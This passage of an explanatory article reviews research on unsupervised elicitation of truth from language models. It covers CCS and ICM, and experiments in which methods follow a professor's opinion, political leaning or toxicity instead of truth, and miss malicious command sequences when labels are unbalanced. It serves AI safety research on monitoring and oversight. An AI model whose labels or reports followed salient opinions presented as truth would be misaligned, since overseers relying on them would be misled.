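Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to face the same difficulty. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be consistent, so stricter consistency conditions may still pick out someone else's opinion.

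### Does mutual predictability answer the objection?

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer. Their method, ICM, outperformed CCS, scoring 77.0% against 67.0% on GSM8K and 68.0% against 53.0% on Alpaca.

The condition excludes many of the properties covered by Farquhar and colleagues' proof. If coin tosses decide 100 labels, each has a probability of about 0.5 given the others, and the log probabilities sum to about −69. If the labels follow the truth and the model can predict each with probability 0.8, the sum is about −22, so random labels score much lower.

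But labels that follow a visible clue can score higher than either. Suppose a claim is labelled "true" whenever Alice agrees with it. After seeing a few examples, a model might predict each label with probability 0.99, for a sum of only −1. Rules against contradictions don't exclude these labels, because Alice never calls both A and B the better answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether the search still settles on the truth. It might, because it doesn't examine every set of labels, and after its random start it gives each item the label to which the model assigns the highest probability.

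### A professor's opinion, safe commands and political claims

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They also tested CCS, PCA and a probe trained on whether one number is larger than another, an easy task with known answers. None of the methods involved fine-tuning the language model. For the unsupervised probes, they used gold labels to decide which direction meant "true", so those probes' results are somewhat inflated.

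Methods can lose accuracy when another feature is more salient than truth. Canavan and colleagues had a model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two.

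They then used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. In a similar test, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, and most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting, the stand-in for ICM, was the exception in that test, so it didn't always follow the more salient feature.

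**Unbalanced labels.** A developer looking for rare failures may have almost no examples of them. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The version of bootstrapping that Shrivastava and colleagues describe labels half the examples in each prompt "true" and half "false", so if every sequence is safe, all the "malicious" labels are wrong.

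The probe trained on comparisons of numbers never used the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Even the higher score may not come only from detecting malice. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have improved its score by recognising the weaker model's writing.

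Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On arithmetic, CCS and PCA did worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when all were incorrect. That is surprising, because subtracting the average activity should remove whatever the statements have in common, including the fact that they are false.

**Questions without an answer.** The last test mixed arithmetic solutions with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

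relative confidence = ½ × variance of arithmetic scores / variance of all scores

with equal weight on the two kinds of item. If arithmetic scores are split evenly between +1 and −1 and every political claim gets 0, the result is 1. If political scores are split the same way as arithmetic ones, it is 0.5. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic.

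*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, describes two causes. Some methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. ICM labels every item true or false, so it cannot leave a political claim undecided. A model trained on labels like these would learn a political position as if it were a fact.

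### What helped a little

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth, and weighted them by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the number comparisons. The second trained a single probe jointly on the CCS loss and the number comparisons. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the influence of political leaning in the fact-checking test, but not the influence of toxicity in the comments. No method did well on all three challenges. They also tried the fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which adjusts groups of similar activations separately, but it made no appreciable difference in the test with the professor.

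Mahbub and colleagues instead asked people for a few labels. They used ICM to find labels that the other labels predicted poorly, and human answers to those questions helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. But labels that followed the professor would predict one another very well, so the procedure would be unlikely to send them to a person.

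### Where the two sides stand

Farquhar and colleagues' main objection, that consistency doesn't single out the truth, holds up. They also predicted that newer methods would pick up other people's opinions, and most of the newer methods that Canavan and colleagues tested did. But the small effects of punctuation and tense show that a distracting feature has to be quite prominent to do much harm. On ordinary arithmetic and preference data, correctness or helpfulness seems prominent enough for unsupervised labels to work nearly as well as a few thousand gold ones.

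Wen and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that coherent labels can bring out a concept the model already has, provided that concept is the one that best organises the data. They do not show that coherence reveals truth. These experiments did not test whether ICM's labels would follow the professor, though its score gives some reason to expect that they might.

For tasks that people can grade, a small sample of gold labels would reveal the problem, since labels that followed the professor would be right only about half the time. But Wen and colleagues designed ICM for tasks too hard for people to grade, where even a small sample would be hard to get.
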